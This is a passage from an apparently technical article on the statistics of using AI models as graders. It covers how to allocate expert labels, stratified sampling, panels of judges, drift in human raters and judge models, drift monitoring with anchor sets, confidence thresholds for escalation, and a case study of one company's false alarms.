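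Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on real benchmarks. With GPT-4 judging chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, it was often far lower, and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. The theorem still holds, but the measured savings are dated because the models are from 2024 and earlier.

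In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a squared correlation of 0.6 multiplied the effective number of labels by about 2.3. This is consistent with the theorem because Arawjo varied the correlation directly, without requiring the judge to be less accurate than what it grades, and many of the simulations used rating scales. For pass/fail grades, a squared correlation of 0.6 is possible only if the judge is more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. If the judge makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the labels needed by three-quarters.

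For rubric grading, the main question is therefore whether checking an answer is easier than writing one. A judge can easily check that an answer names chest pain as an emergency, even if the judge would often forget to mention it in its own answer. But to apply a criterion such as "recommends the right treatment", the judge may need as much medical knowledge as the assistant. Hiring cheaper human graders does not avoid the limit, because the theorem also applies to nonexperts who are no more accurate than the model.

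### More answers or more raters per answer

An evaluator with money for 200 expert grades could have one expert grade each of 200 answers, or two experts grade each of 100. For estimating an average, more answers are better. If $k$ experts grade each answer and the budget pays for $B$ grades in total, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{B}$$

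where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between answers and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance between grades of the same answer. A larger $k$ always increases this figure. In HealthBench's physician grades, roughly 38% of the variance lies between cases and 62% within them. With similar grades, assigning two experts to 100 answers would make the margin about 17% wider than assigning one expert to each of 200.

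*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern for rankings of AI systems. For the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per document produced consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

Measuring the judge's error rates is different, because the experts' random mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose 70% of answers truly pass, each expert is right 90% of the time, and the judge is perfect. One expert will fail 34% of all answers, 27% correctly and 7% by mistake. The judge correctly passes the 7%, so its measured specificity is only 79% (27/34). Rating more answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Using the majority vote of three independent experts as the label raises measured specificity to 94%.

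Matching how expert opinions are divided also requires several experts per answer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. Adding ratings per item helped detect differences more than adding items did on two of the three measures tested, including average absolute error, while adding items helped more on the third. Even with 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance on average absolute error, and few companies could afford that many physicians.

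The number of ratings needed grows again if the conclusion should hold for a different group of raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked how each person rated across items instead of treating every rating as if it came from a new person. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. Giving each batch of items its own group of raters also increased the variance, because a lenient group raises the scores of its whole batch. Mixing experts across batches is therefore better.

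For most rubric evaluations, a sensible compromise is to collect one expert grade for most answers and three for a random subset. The subset shows how much the experts disagree and provides better labels for measuring the judge's errors. It can also be used to test whether the judge could replace a rater. Omar and colleagues found panels of three the most efficient for this purpose. Their test needs more items when the verdicts are yes/no or each item has few ratings.

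### Which answers the experts should grade

A simple random sample is always safe, but the judge's scores can improve on it. In stratified sampling, the company sorts answers into groups, or strata, by the judge's score, has experts grade some of each, and weights each group's average by its share of all answers:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of answers in group $h$ and $\bar y_h$ is the average grade the experts gave in that group. The judge passed 1,380 of the 2,000 answers and failed 620. If the company bought 200 new grades for these answers, it would assign 138 to the judge's passes and 62 to its fails. The margin would be about 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for a simple random sample without the judge.

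Tuned prediction-powered inference gave the company the same margin of 5.2 points, because both methods use the judge's verdict to remove the same part of the random variation. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much the two methods overlap on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. Every item had a human grade, so the researchers could hide the grades, reveal only those a method called for, and compare its estimate with the result from all the grades.

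With a quarter of the items labeled, simple random sampling had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data than proportional sampling from ten score groups. For one question-answering system, the error was nearly three times as high. After stratification, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend sampling proportionally within score groups and taking a weighted average of the human grades, which also avoids having to fit a correction. Using too many groups can make the results worse. With 100 labels on one dataset, ten score groups for each type of task left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each, and five score groups worked better.

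Proportional sampling is slightly suboptimal because groups in which experts' verdicts vary more should get a larger share of the labels. Under Neyman allocation, the optimal number of labels for each group is proportional to $N_h S_h$, where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the experts' verdicts in that group. The company would grade 126 of the judge's passes and 74 of its fails, which would reduce the variance by less than 2%.

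The company would also have to guess $S_h$ in advance, and a bad guess can increase the error. Liu and colleagues estimated it from the uncertainty in the scores. Across the 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the top group's scores were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut its share from 25 labels to five. But people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that group, so five labels were too few.

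Allocating labels between criteria is less risky if earlier grades show where the judge is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with 500 ratings on each of two dimensions, where the squared correlation is 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The best design uses 94 expert labels, 33 on the first dimension and 61 on the second, while sampling both at the same rate would take about 101. The reduction in labels reached 12.9% when the gap between the squared correlations was very large, but was barely over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

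A more aggressive approach is to send experts the answers the judge most likely got wrong. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes two versions. One selects the answers on which the model reports the lowest confidence. The other trains a program to predict the model's errors, samples answers in proportion to their predicted error, and mixes in 10% uniform sampling. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) starts with a uniformly random round to find where the model errs, then concentrates the remaining labels there.

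Because these samples contain too many difficult answers, the evaluator has to reweight them. If answer $i$ had a known probability $\pi_i$ of going to an expert, an unbiased estimate of the pass rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat y_i+\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\right]$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the judge's verdict, $y_i$ is the expert's, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if an expert graded the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 answers like it. The formula works only if every answer had some chance of selection. Taking just the lowest-confidence answers breaks this rule, and no weighting can then reveal the mistakes that the judge made confidently. Mixing in some uniform sampling avoids the problem.

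Sampling can also aim for a precise estimate of the judge's agreement with experts rather than of the pass rate. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) proposes seven ways to choose items for this purpose, which improved the precision of the intraclass correlation by up to 41% over random sampling. *Metric Match* (2026) uses scores from several models to help choose a subset on which the measured agreement will be close to the agreement on all items. Such a subset is not a random sample of the answers, so its plain pass rate may be a biased estimate of the pass rate on all answers.

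### Finding enough failures

Specificity is usually the least certain number because failures are rarer than passes. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest choosing how many truly good and truly bad answers to include in the calibration set. They start with a pilot of about ten of each. If the judge's error rates are low, the Rogan-Gladen interval is shortest when the numbers of bad and good answers, $m_0$ and $m_1$, satisfy

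$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac1{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}\;m_1$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate, $\hat q_1$ its sensitivity and $\hat q_0$ its specificity. For the company, this gives about 88 bad answers and 112 good ones, instead of the 60 and 140 in its random sample. The margin would shrink only from 9.3 to 8.9 points.

Extra failures are hard to find because nobody knows which answers are bad until an expert has graded them. If 95% of answers pass, experts would have to grade about 1,200 random answers to find 60 failures. They could grade only the answers that the judge failed, where bad answers are more common, but they would then never see the bad answers that the judge passed. With the company's judge, fewer than 2% of the passed answers would be bad, so grading 100 of them would uncover one or two. Developers could also write bad answers on purpose,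 but these might be easier or harder for the judge to catch than the assistant's real mistakes.

### Panels of judges

When a company can't afford more expert labels, adding more AI judges may not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested this on three tasks from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which many people labeled the same language-understanding questions. The judges shared so many mistakes that a panel of 32 was equivalent to only about two independent votes when answers were scored as right or wrong. The panel estimated how people's labels were divided about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels did. The projected estimate from an unlimited number of similar judges was barely better.

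Extra judges can also increase the number of expert labels needed. The most flexible way to combine judges is to use expert labels to estimate how often answers with each pattern of verdicts pass. This can capture, for example, that two judges are reliable only when they agree. But seven pass/fail judges can produce 128 patterns, so 200 labels would average fewer than two per pattern, and some patterns would have none.

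Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler methods, like averaging the judges' scores or weighting each judge by its reliability. They used seven judges, four datasets and 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. Even with the most labels, the tables that did best in validation used only about two to four of the seven judges on average.

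A table can be the better choice when the judges' verdicts are informative mainly in combination. Zhu and colleagues built an artificial task in which the correct answer depended on the joint pattern of six judges' verdicts. With 16 labels for fitting, about 77% of new answers had a pattern that did not appear in the fitting data. With 512 labels, none did, and the table's mean squared error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061. They found little sign of such interactions in the real datasets.

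As a default, Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to choose and order the judges, half to fit the method that combines them, and a quarter to select the final version. The company's 200 labels would then split into 50, 100 and 50, leaving none for an independent check of the chosen panel.

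## How human and model judgment drift apart

The company's 200 double-graded answers show how one judge, using one version of the rubric, compared with one group of experts on one version of the assistant. Suppose six months later the experts grade 50 new answers and the judge agrees with them on 39, so agreement has fallen from 84% to 78%.

This may be chance. If the judge's long-run agreement is still 84%, the standard error for a random batch of 50 is

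$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{50}} \approx 0.052$$

so 78% is only 1.2 standard errors below the old rate, and about one batch in six would contain 39 agreements or fewer. The original 84% is also an estimate. Allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 7. The company can't conclude that the judge is fine, either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point fall, it would need about 320 fresh answers, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

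If the fall is real, it could have any of five causes, and all of them look the same on a chart of agreement. To tell them apart, the company can keep a set of old answers and have both the judge and the experts grade them again:

| What changed | Judge on the old answers | Experts on the old answers |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' criteria | Same verdicts | Most experts change their grades on the same kinds of answer |
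| One expert's leniency | Same verdicts | That expert's pass rate moves and the others' do not |
| The rubric's wording | Verdicts may change, and change back under the old wording | Grades may change too |
| The judge model | Verdicts change even under the old wording | Same grades |
| The assistant's answers | Same verdicts | Same grades, so agreement is lower only on new answers |

"Same" here means the same apart from random variation, which can be large for experts.

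### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" based on a study of nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built for creating automatic graders. In sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, the practitioners evaluated a prompt that told a language model to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. A model then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, as code or as instructions for a judge model, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the graders that best match the user's marks.

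The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some of them only by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Some participants changed earlier grades, and one twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

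The participants were writing criteria for a new task and had about an hour, so the study can't show whether experts with a tested rubric would keep revising it. It also didn't measure how many grades changed. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to what the model produced. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising questions about what a law means.

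Some changes in how evaluators grade are plainly mistakes that no one would want to write into the rubric. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded model answers over three rounds. They merged the criteria into a few overall impressions and tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

Other apparent changes are mostly noise. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is, despite its title, better evidence that raters are inconsistent than that their judgment drifts. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They were not told that one human-written idea appeared in both rounds, and their two ratings of it had an intraclass correlation of only 0.59. An individual's rating would have to move by more than 4.4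 points on the 0-to-10 scale to be convincing evidence of a change of mind. The average rating rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), and the weights that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change.

The repeated idea also served as a check on apparent progress. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose AI-generated ideas for the second. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. Subtracting the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea changed the difference to −0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared, but the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible.

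### Learning, slipping and old labels

Whether a changed criterion is an error depends on why it changed. Suppose the company's experts at first pass answers that say "see a doctor if it gets worse". After reading a few dozen, they realize that a worried user can't tell from this advice which symptoms are urgent, and they start failing those answers. They have learned what the criterion requires. If they instead start passing vague answers because nearly every answer is vague, their standard has slipped.

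In the proper-noun case, the two participants may have seen that their rule was needlessly strict, or they may have loosened it to match what the model could manage. A company can find out which happened by mixing early and late answers, hiding the dates, and asking experts to explain which reading of the criterion serves the user better.

If the standard has slipped, the old labels are still good and the experts should regrade the recent answers. If the experts have learned something, the old labels reflect a standard the company no longer uses, and combining them with new ones would bias any correction based on them. A stricter reading can only turn passes into fails, so the experts would need to regrade only the 140 answers they passed, or only the 60 they failed if the new reading is looser.

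The company should also number each version of the criteria, because pass rates from before and after a change are not comparable until it regrades the old answers. Goldfarb and colleagues freeze their standards while developers revise the judge, and a company can do the same if it sets dates for revisiting the standards.

### Raters who become harsher or more lenient

An expert can also keep the same criterion but apply it more strictly or generously over time. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that the severity of essay raters shifted toward the average over five successive periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that neither their severity nor their consistency was stable from year to year. The group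 as a whole was steadier and more predictable when its members stayed than after many newcomers joined.

These shifts don't necessarily affect final scores much. In *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*, Li and Brown (2013) had raters rescore old responses when the same test was reused, and found only differences that random variation could explain. According to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the total effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

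Large testing programs train and monitor many raters, whose individual shifts partly cancel out. A company with one or two physician graders lacks this protection. If its physicians differ in leniency as much as HealthBench's physicians do, replacing a sole grader with another would typically move the pass rate by about 9 points, even if the assistant stayed the same.

Testing organizations look for rater drift by trend scoring, in which current raters score a selection of old papers without seeing the original marks. They commonly compare the old and new average scores or measure how often the two scores match exactly (*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, 2022). But the selection of papers can create the appearance of drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which the same rater behavior looks stable,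 more lenient or harsher, depending only on how many high-scoring and low-scoring papers are in the set.

Experts can seem to have become much more lenient even when their standards haven't changed. HealthBench reports how often its physicians marked criteria as met and how often they disagreed. At those rates, a second physician would pass about 85% of the answers that the first one passed, and 49% of those that the first one failed. If a company picks 50 old passes and 50 old fails for regrading, about 67 of the 100 will pass the second time. This happens because many of the original fails were borderline, and the company included too many of them by picking so many fails.

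A random sample of old answers avoids this illusion. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution also works for nonrandom samples. For each original score, they compare the new scores with those a second rater gave to similar papers at the time. In their simulations, only this comparison detected drift reliably.

In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) tracked the gap between GRE raters and ETS's automatic scoring engine for signs that the human scores had drifted. A company could do the same with an AI judge, as long as it keeps the judge unchanged. However, if the company has updated its assistant, a wider gap might only mean that the judge scores the new answers less accurately.

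### Edits to the rubric

Experts can often guess what a badly worded criterion is meant to reward, but a model judge may respond to details that the criterion's author thought unimportant. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a 2026 paper, calls the result "rubric-induced preference drift". It reports natural-looking edits that preserved a rubric's criteria and passed the usual benchmark checks, yet cut the judge's accuracy on the target domain by up to 27.9%. That is the largest effect, so it tells us little about the typical edit. But it shows that a benchmark can miss serious damage, which then carries over into models trained on the judge's labels.

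Suppose the company changes a rubric item from "tells the user which symptoms need urgent care" to "clearly lists the symptoms that need urgent care". On a benchmark where most good answers contain bullet points, the judge may do as well as before. If the company's assistant answers in conversational paragraphs, the judge may start failing good answers because they contain no list.

A judge can also respond too little to a change in the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from Gemma and LLaMA models, using another model to reverse the meaning of the criteria. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of the Gemma answers and 32.2% of the LLaMA answers. Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the reversals, may have produced some faulty ones, so these figures may overstate the problem. Still, a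 company that tightens a criterion can't assume that its judge will become stricter. If the experts follow the new wording and the judge doesn't, their agreement will fall as soon as the criterion changes.

Hong and colleagues reordered and paraphrased their rubrics to test the effect of harmless edits. Results tended to shift more for methods in which the judge relied directly on the rubric's text than for their checklist method.

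A bad rubric is still worth fixing. The HealthBench data gave little sign that rewording would help, but Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a case from school testing where it did. The rubric originally called for "a thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument, and was revised to call for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.

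The company can isolate the effect of an edit by running the same judge on the same answers with both versions of the text. The answers should come from its own assistant, and an expert should review each answer whose verdict changed.

### A new model behind the judge

If the judge runs on a provider's servers, an update can change its verdicts even if the company hasn't changed the rubric. Rescoring old answers is a sensitive way to detect this because the answers stay the same. For example, an updated judge might change its verdict on 14 of the company's 200 answers, with 12 of the changes moving away from the expert's grade. Agreement would then fall from 84% to 79%. If the update had made the judge neither better nor worse, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A five-point difference between two separate samples of 200 answers could easily be due to chance.

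Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this into a continuous check. The company keeps a fixed set of human-graded items, called anchors, and the current judge regularly rescores one chosen at random. A running total, $W$, starts at 1 and changes after each rescoring:

$$W_i = W_{i-1}\,\bigl[1+\lambda_i\,(q_0-g_i)\bigr]$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $q_0$ is the average gap before monitoring began. The size of each bet that the judge has become harsher is $\lambda_i$, which is chosen from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier averages 1, and the chance that $W$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A second total tracks bets that the judge has become more lenient. If the company monitors one criterion and raises an alarm when either total reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at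 most 10%, however often it checks.

Ordinary significance tests lack this protection. When Li repeated a standard test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing changed.

To simulate a model update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of chatbot answers. Average scores moved by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the two models gave identical scores to only 63% to 83% of the answers, depending on the criterion. With 200 anchors, one rescored after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 answers. With 50 anchors, one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four. Because the method tracks the average gap, it can miss changes that cancel out, so the company should also count changed verdicts.

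Anchors also help show whether a falling score means a worse assistant or a harsher judge. Li gave the judge stricter instructions and ran an alarm for falling scores on new answers alongside the anchor alarm. The rule attributed the drop to the judge if the anchor alarm went off before the other alarm or within a set number of answers after it. The rule wrongly attributed the drop to the assistant alone in 29 of 120 runs with a limit of 50 answers, and in 10 with a limit of 300. Waiting longer delays the diagnosis but doesn't make a false alarm about the judge more likely.

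Li's rule assumes that the human grades on the anchors are still right. It also does not cover a judge that behaves exactly as before but has become less accurate because the new answers differ from the old ones.

### Judges that age as the answers change

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of aging. The researchers used three training methods to train three models to judge which of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem was correct. Both answers came from the same model. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

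All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers also did worse on the weaker models' answers in eight of nine cases, which suggests that unfamiliar answers are harder to judge regardless of the model's strength. The clearest evidence comes from comparing judges on the same newer models' answers, where training on similar answers improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

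Updating an old judge can work nearly as well as training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave three of the older judges further training on the newer answers. Two of them came within a point of judges trained only on those answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind. Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points.

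These judges were fairly small and chose between mathematics answers from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers don't transfer to a current model grading against a medical rubric. But a judge without fine-tuning can become outdated in a similar way if its developers wrote its instructions and chose its examples by studying an old assistant's mistakes.

An agreement chart can hide this. In the earlier example, 80% of the new version's answers are good, and the judge catches only half of the bad ones. Agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, hardly lower than before. The chart can also make the judge seem to have drifted when it hasn't. If the assistant gets worse and only 40% of its answers are good, agreement falls to 78% with no change in the judge's error rates. The company should therefore track sensitivity and specificity separately.

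To confirm that the new answers caused the drift, the same experts and the same judge can grade old and new answers mixed in random order. This also rules out that the experts were just grading more strictly when the new answers arrived.

### A monitoring routine

The company can use its 200 double-graded answers as anchors, provided that developers stop using them to improve the judge. Otherwise, agreement on the anchors would stay high while agreement on new answers fell, which looks exactly like a change in the assistant. The routine has four parts:

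1. The judge rescores all the anchors every week, and before any planned change to its model, instructions or rubric. Running the unchanged judge twice at the start shows how many verdicts differ by chance.
2. Every three months, each expert regrades a random sample of the anchors, mixed in with new answers and without the earlier grades.
3. Every month, experts grade 50 randomly chosen new answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.
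4. The company plots the monthly agreement on a chart with limits three standard errors from the original rate.

For 50 answers, the lower limit is 0.84 − 3 × 0.052, or about 68%, so 34 or fewer agreements would trigger an investigation. If nothing has changed, this happens in about 0.38% of months, or about once every 22 years. If the monthly false-alarm rate were 5%, the company would have a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm each year.

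Because these limits are wide, the chart detects only large falls in agreement. If true agreement drops to 78%, the chance of an alarm in any given month is only about 7%. The company should therefore also pool the results every six months, when it will have 300 new answers, including about 90 failures, which is enough for a rough estimate of specificity.

How to recalibrate depends on what has changed. If only the judge has changed, the experts' grades on the anchors are still valid, and the company can reuse them to recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If one expert has become more lenient, that expert needs retraining and someone else should regrade the affected answers. If a criterion has changed, the company needs a new version of the rubric and new grades wherever the change could matter.

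The company should recalibrate the judge after each major new version of the assistant, even without an alarm, because the old anchors can't show how the judge handles the new version's answers. It should have experts grade a random sample of those answers before it publishes a corrected pass rate. Some of the sampled answers can then replace the oldest anchors. If the experts grade the new anchors in the same sessions as some of the ones being replaced, the company can tell whether a shift in grades comes from the answers or from a change in the experts.

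## Steering outputs through review and training

A company can use the judge's ratings to decide which answers to release, withhold or send to an expert, and to train the assistant. A wrong verdict in review affects one answer, but training on a mistake that the judge makes consistently can change how the assistant answers everyone.

### Setting an escalation threshold

Suppose the company's judge reports its confidence in each verdict. The company wants to act on confident verdicts without review and escalate the rest. The judge was at least 95% confident on 60 of the 200 double-graded answers, and the experts agreed with 57 of those verdicts.

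Matching 57 of 60 ratings is 95% agreement, but the sample is small. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound is about 88%, because a judge with 88% long-run agreement would match 57 or more of 60 about one time in 20. To show that agreement is at least 95%, the company would need 59 matches out of 59, or 150 out of 153.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn this bound into a rule for choosing a threshold. Let $\alpha$ be the highest rate of disagreement the company will accept, and $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ the upper bound on disagreement among answers with confidence of at least $\lambda$. The threshold is

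$$\hat\lambda = \inf\{\lambda : \hat R^+(\lambda') \le \alpha \ \text{ for all } \lambda' \ge \lambda\}$$

In practice, the company starts with the highest threshold and works down until the bound fails. If it wants at least 85% agreement, the calculation might look like this:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers | Experts agreed | Lower bound on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 0.88 |
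| 90% | 100 | 93 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 140 | 125 | 0.84 |
| Any | 200 | 168 | 0.79 |

The third row misses the target, so the company sets the threshold at 90% and escalates half of its answers. It stops at the first failure because testing many thresholds and keeping the lowest one that passed would give it many chances to pass by luck. If the target were 90% agreement, even the first row would fail, and every answer would go to an expert until the company had more labels.

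Jung and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. They used 500 labeled pairs to set the thresholds and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The rule met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the 90% it was set to guarantee. It left about 44% of the pairs undecided. With GPT-4 as the judge, a threshold chosen without the bound, where observed agreement reached 90%, met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

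The rule works with almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more work for people. GPT-4's own probabilities were much too high. Jung and colleagues instead ran the judge five times, each time with examples graded by a different person, and averaged the results. On one dataset, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. They also had cheap models judge first and pass doubtful pairs to stronger ones.

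Later researchers have worked on the confidence measure and the form of the guarantee. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator and reports that using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment never met an 85% target on two of its four datasets. *SCOPE* (2026) applies conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labeled data to set thresholds with a chosen error rate. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that its guarantees hold only under stated assumptions and do not certify that a verdict is correct. For the company, the main assumption is that new answers resemble the 200 labeled ones, so it should set the threshold again after a major update to the assistant.

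An agreement target also treats wrong passes and wrong fails alike. Suppose 80 of the 100 trusted verdicts are passes and all seven disagreements are wrong passes. Nearly 9% of the answers released without review would be bad, and the lower bound for passes alone would be 0.84, below the target. A medical company should therefore set a separate threshold for passes, and probably for each safety criterion. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that two safety-related measures were among those where model judges differed most from people. It recommends using judges for a first pass and keeping human review for safety-sensitive work.

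### Auditing the answers that nobody escalated

If experts review only the judge's low-confidence verdicts, they never see its confident mistakes. The company therefore also needs to audit a random sample of the verdicts it accepted without expert review.

Suppose it handles 10,000 answers a month, trusts the judge on half, and has experts regrade a random 5% of those, or 250. At the 7% disagreement rate in the table, the experts should find 17 or 18 disagreements. If the rate doubled, they would find about 35. An alarm set at 30 disagreements would catch that doubling within a month about 84% of the time.

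With suitable weights, the audited and escalated answers together also give an estimate of the overall pass rate.

Random audits often miss rare, dangerous answers. If one trusted answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none. To test for such failures, a company can write its own examples, as MagicSchool did.

### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first

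A reviewer who sees "fail, 97% confident" before reading an answer may give that verdict too much weight, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the company's experts had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted them on half of the 32 answers where they would otherwise have disagreed, measured agreement would have risen from 84% to 92% with no improvement in the judge.

The size of this effect in rubric grading is uncertain. Jung and colleagues used existing human labels and did not compare reviewers who saw the judge's verdict with reviewers who did not. The company could run this comparison by showing reviewers the verdict on a random half of the answers. It would need about 250 answers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 84% to 92%.

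More agreement would not prove that the verdict misled reviewers, because the judge may have pointed out something they missed. In *TheoPhysEval*, some physicists found real mistakes in their own solutions after seeing an AI agent's answer. The company can separate persuasion from anchoring by including deliberately wrong verdicts and counting how often reviewers follow them. It should do this only on test items, where a mistake can't reach a user.

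An easy precaution is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the judge's. They can then revise it, and the company keeps both versions. It can use the first as a calibration label and the second to decide what happens to the answer. For audits, reviewers should not know whether an answer was escalated or came from the random sample, since escalation already suggests a problem.

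### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool uses model judges, which it calls evaluators, to look for failures such as factual errors, excessive praise and mishandled crises. Flags go to an analyst, who may recommend changing the product. The judges work after the fact, and a separate moderation system blocks answers.

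Most of the flags were useless. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations, it failed to confirm 94% of them. The team then made three changes to 21 evaluators:

- Many judges now run up to five times on the same answer and raise a flag only if every run fails it.
- Each evaluator uses whichever model the team found worked best for its task.
- Softer rubrics reserve a fail for clear, substantial problems.

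On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic edge cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.6% to 49%, so an analyst had to read about two flags to find a real failure instead of about 167.

These figures probably make the new system look somewhat better than it is. The team compared configurations on the same benchmark it used to report results. People checked all 88 new flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the 4,002 old ones. Precision on real conversations could also be quite different, because it depends on how common failures are.

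Fewer flags can mean more missed failures, so the team also tested the new evaluators on 570 synthetic cases with blatant violations. A person had reviewed each case, and the team had dropped any that were borderline. The evaluators caught all 570. Each evaluator had between 12 and 79 cases, so the 95% lower bound on the catch rate was 73.5% for the smallest set and 95.4% for the largest.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic set does not test moderate or borderline failures. This matters because the unanimous rule sends an answer to the main queue only if all five runs fail it. Suppose a judge fails a blatant violation on every run but a moderate one on only 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, all five will fail the moderate violation only 33% of the time. The rule would then miss two-thirds of moderate violations, even though the judge scored 100% on the synthetic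 set. Answers with a split verdict are recorded only as "minority reports".

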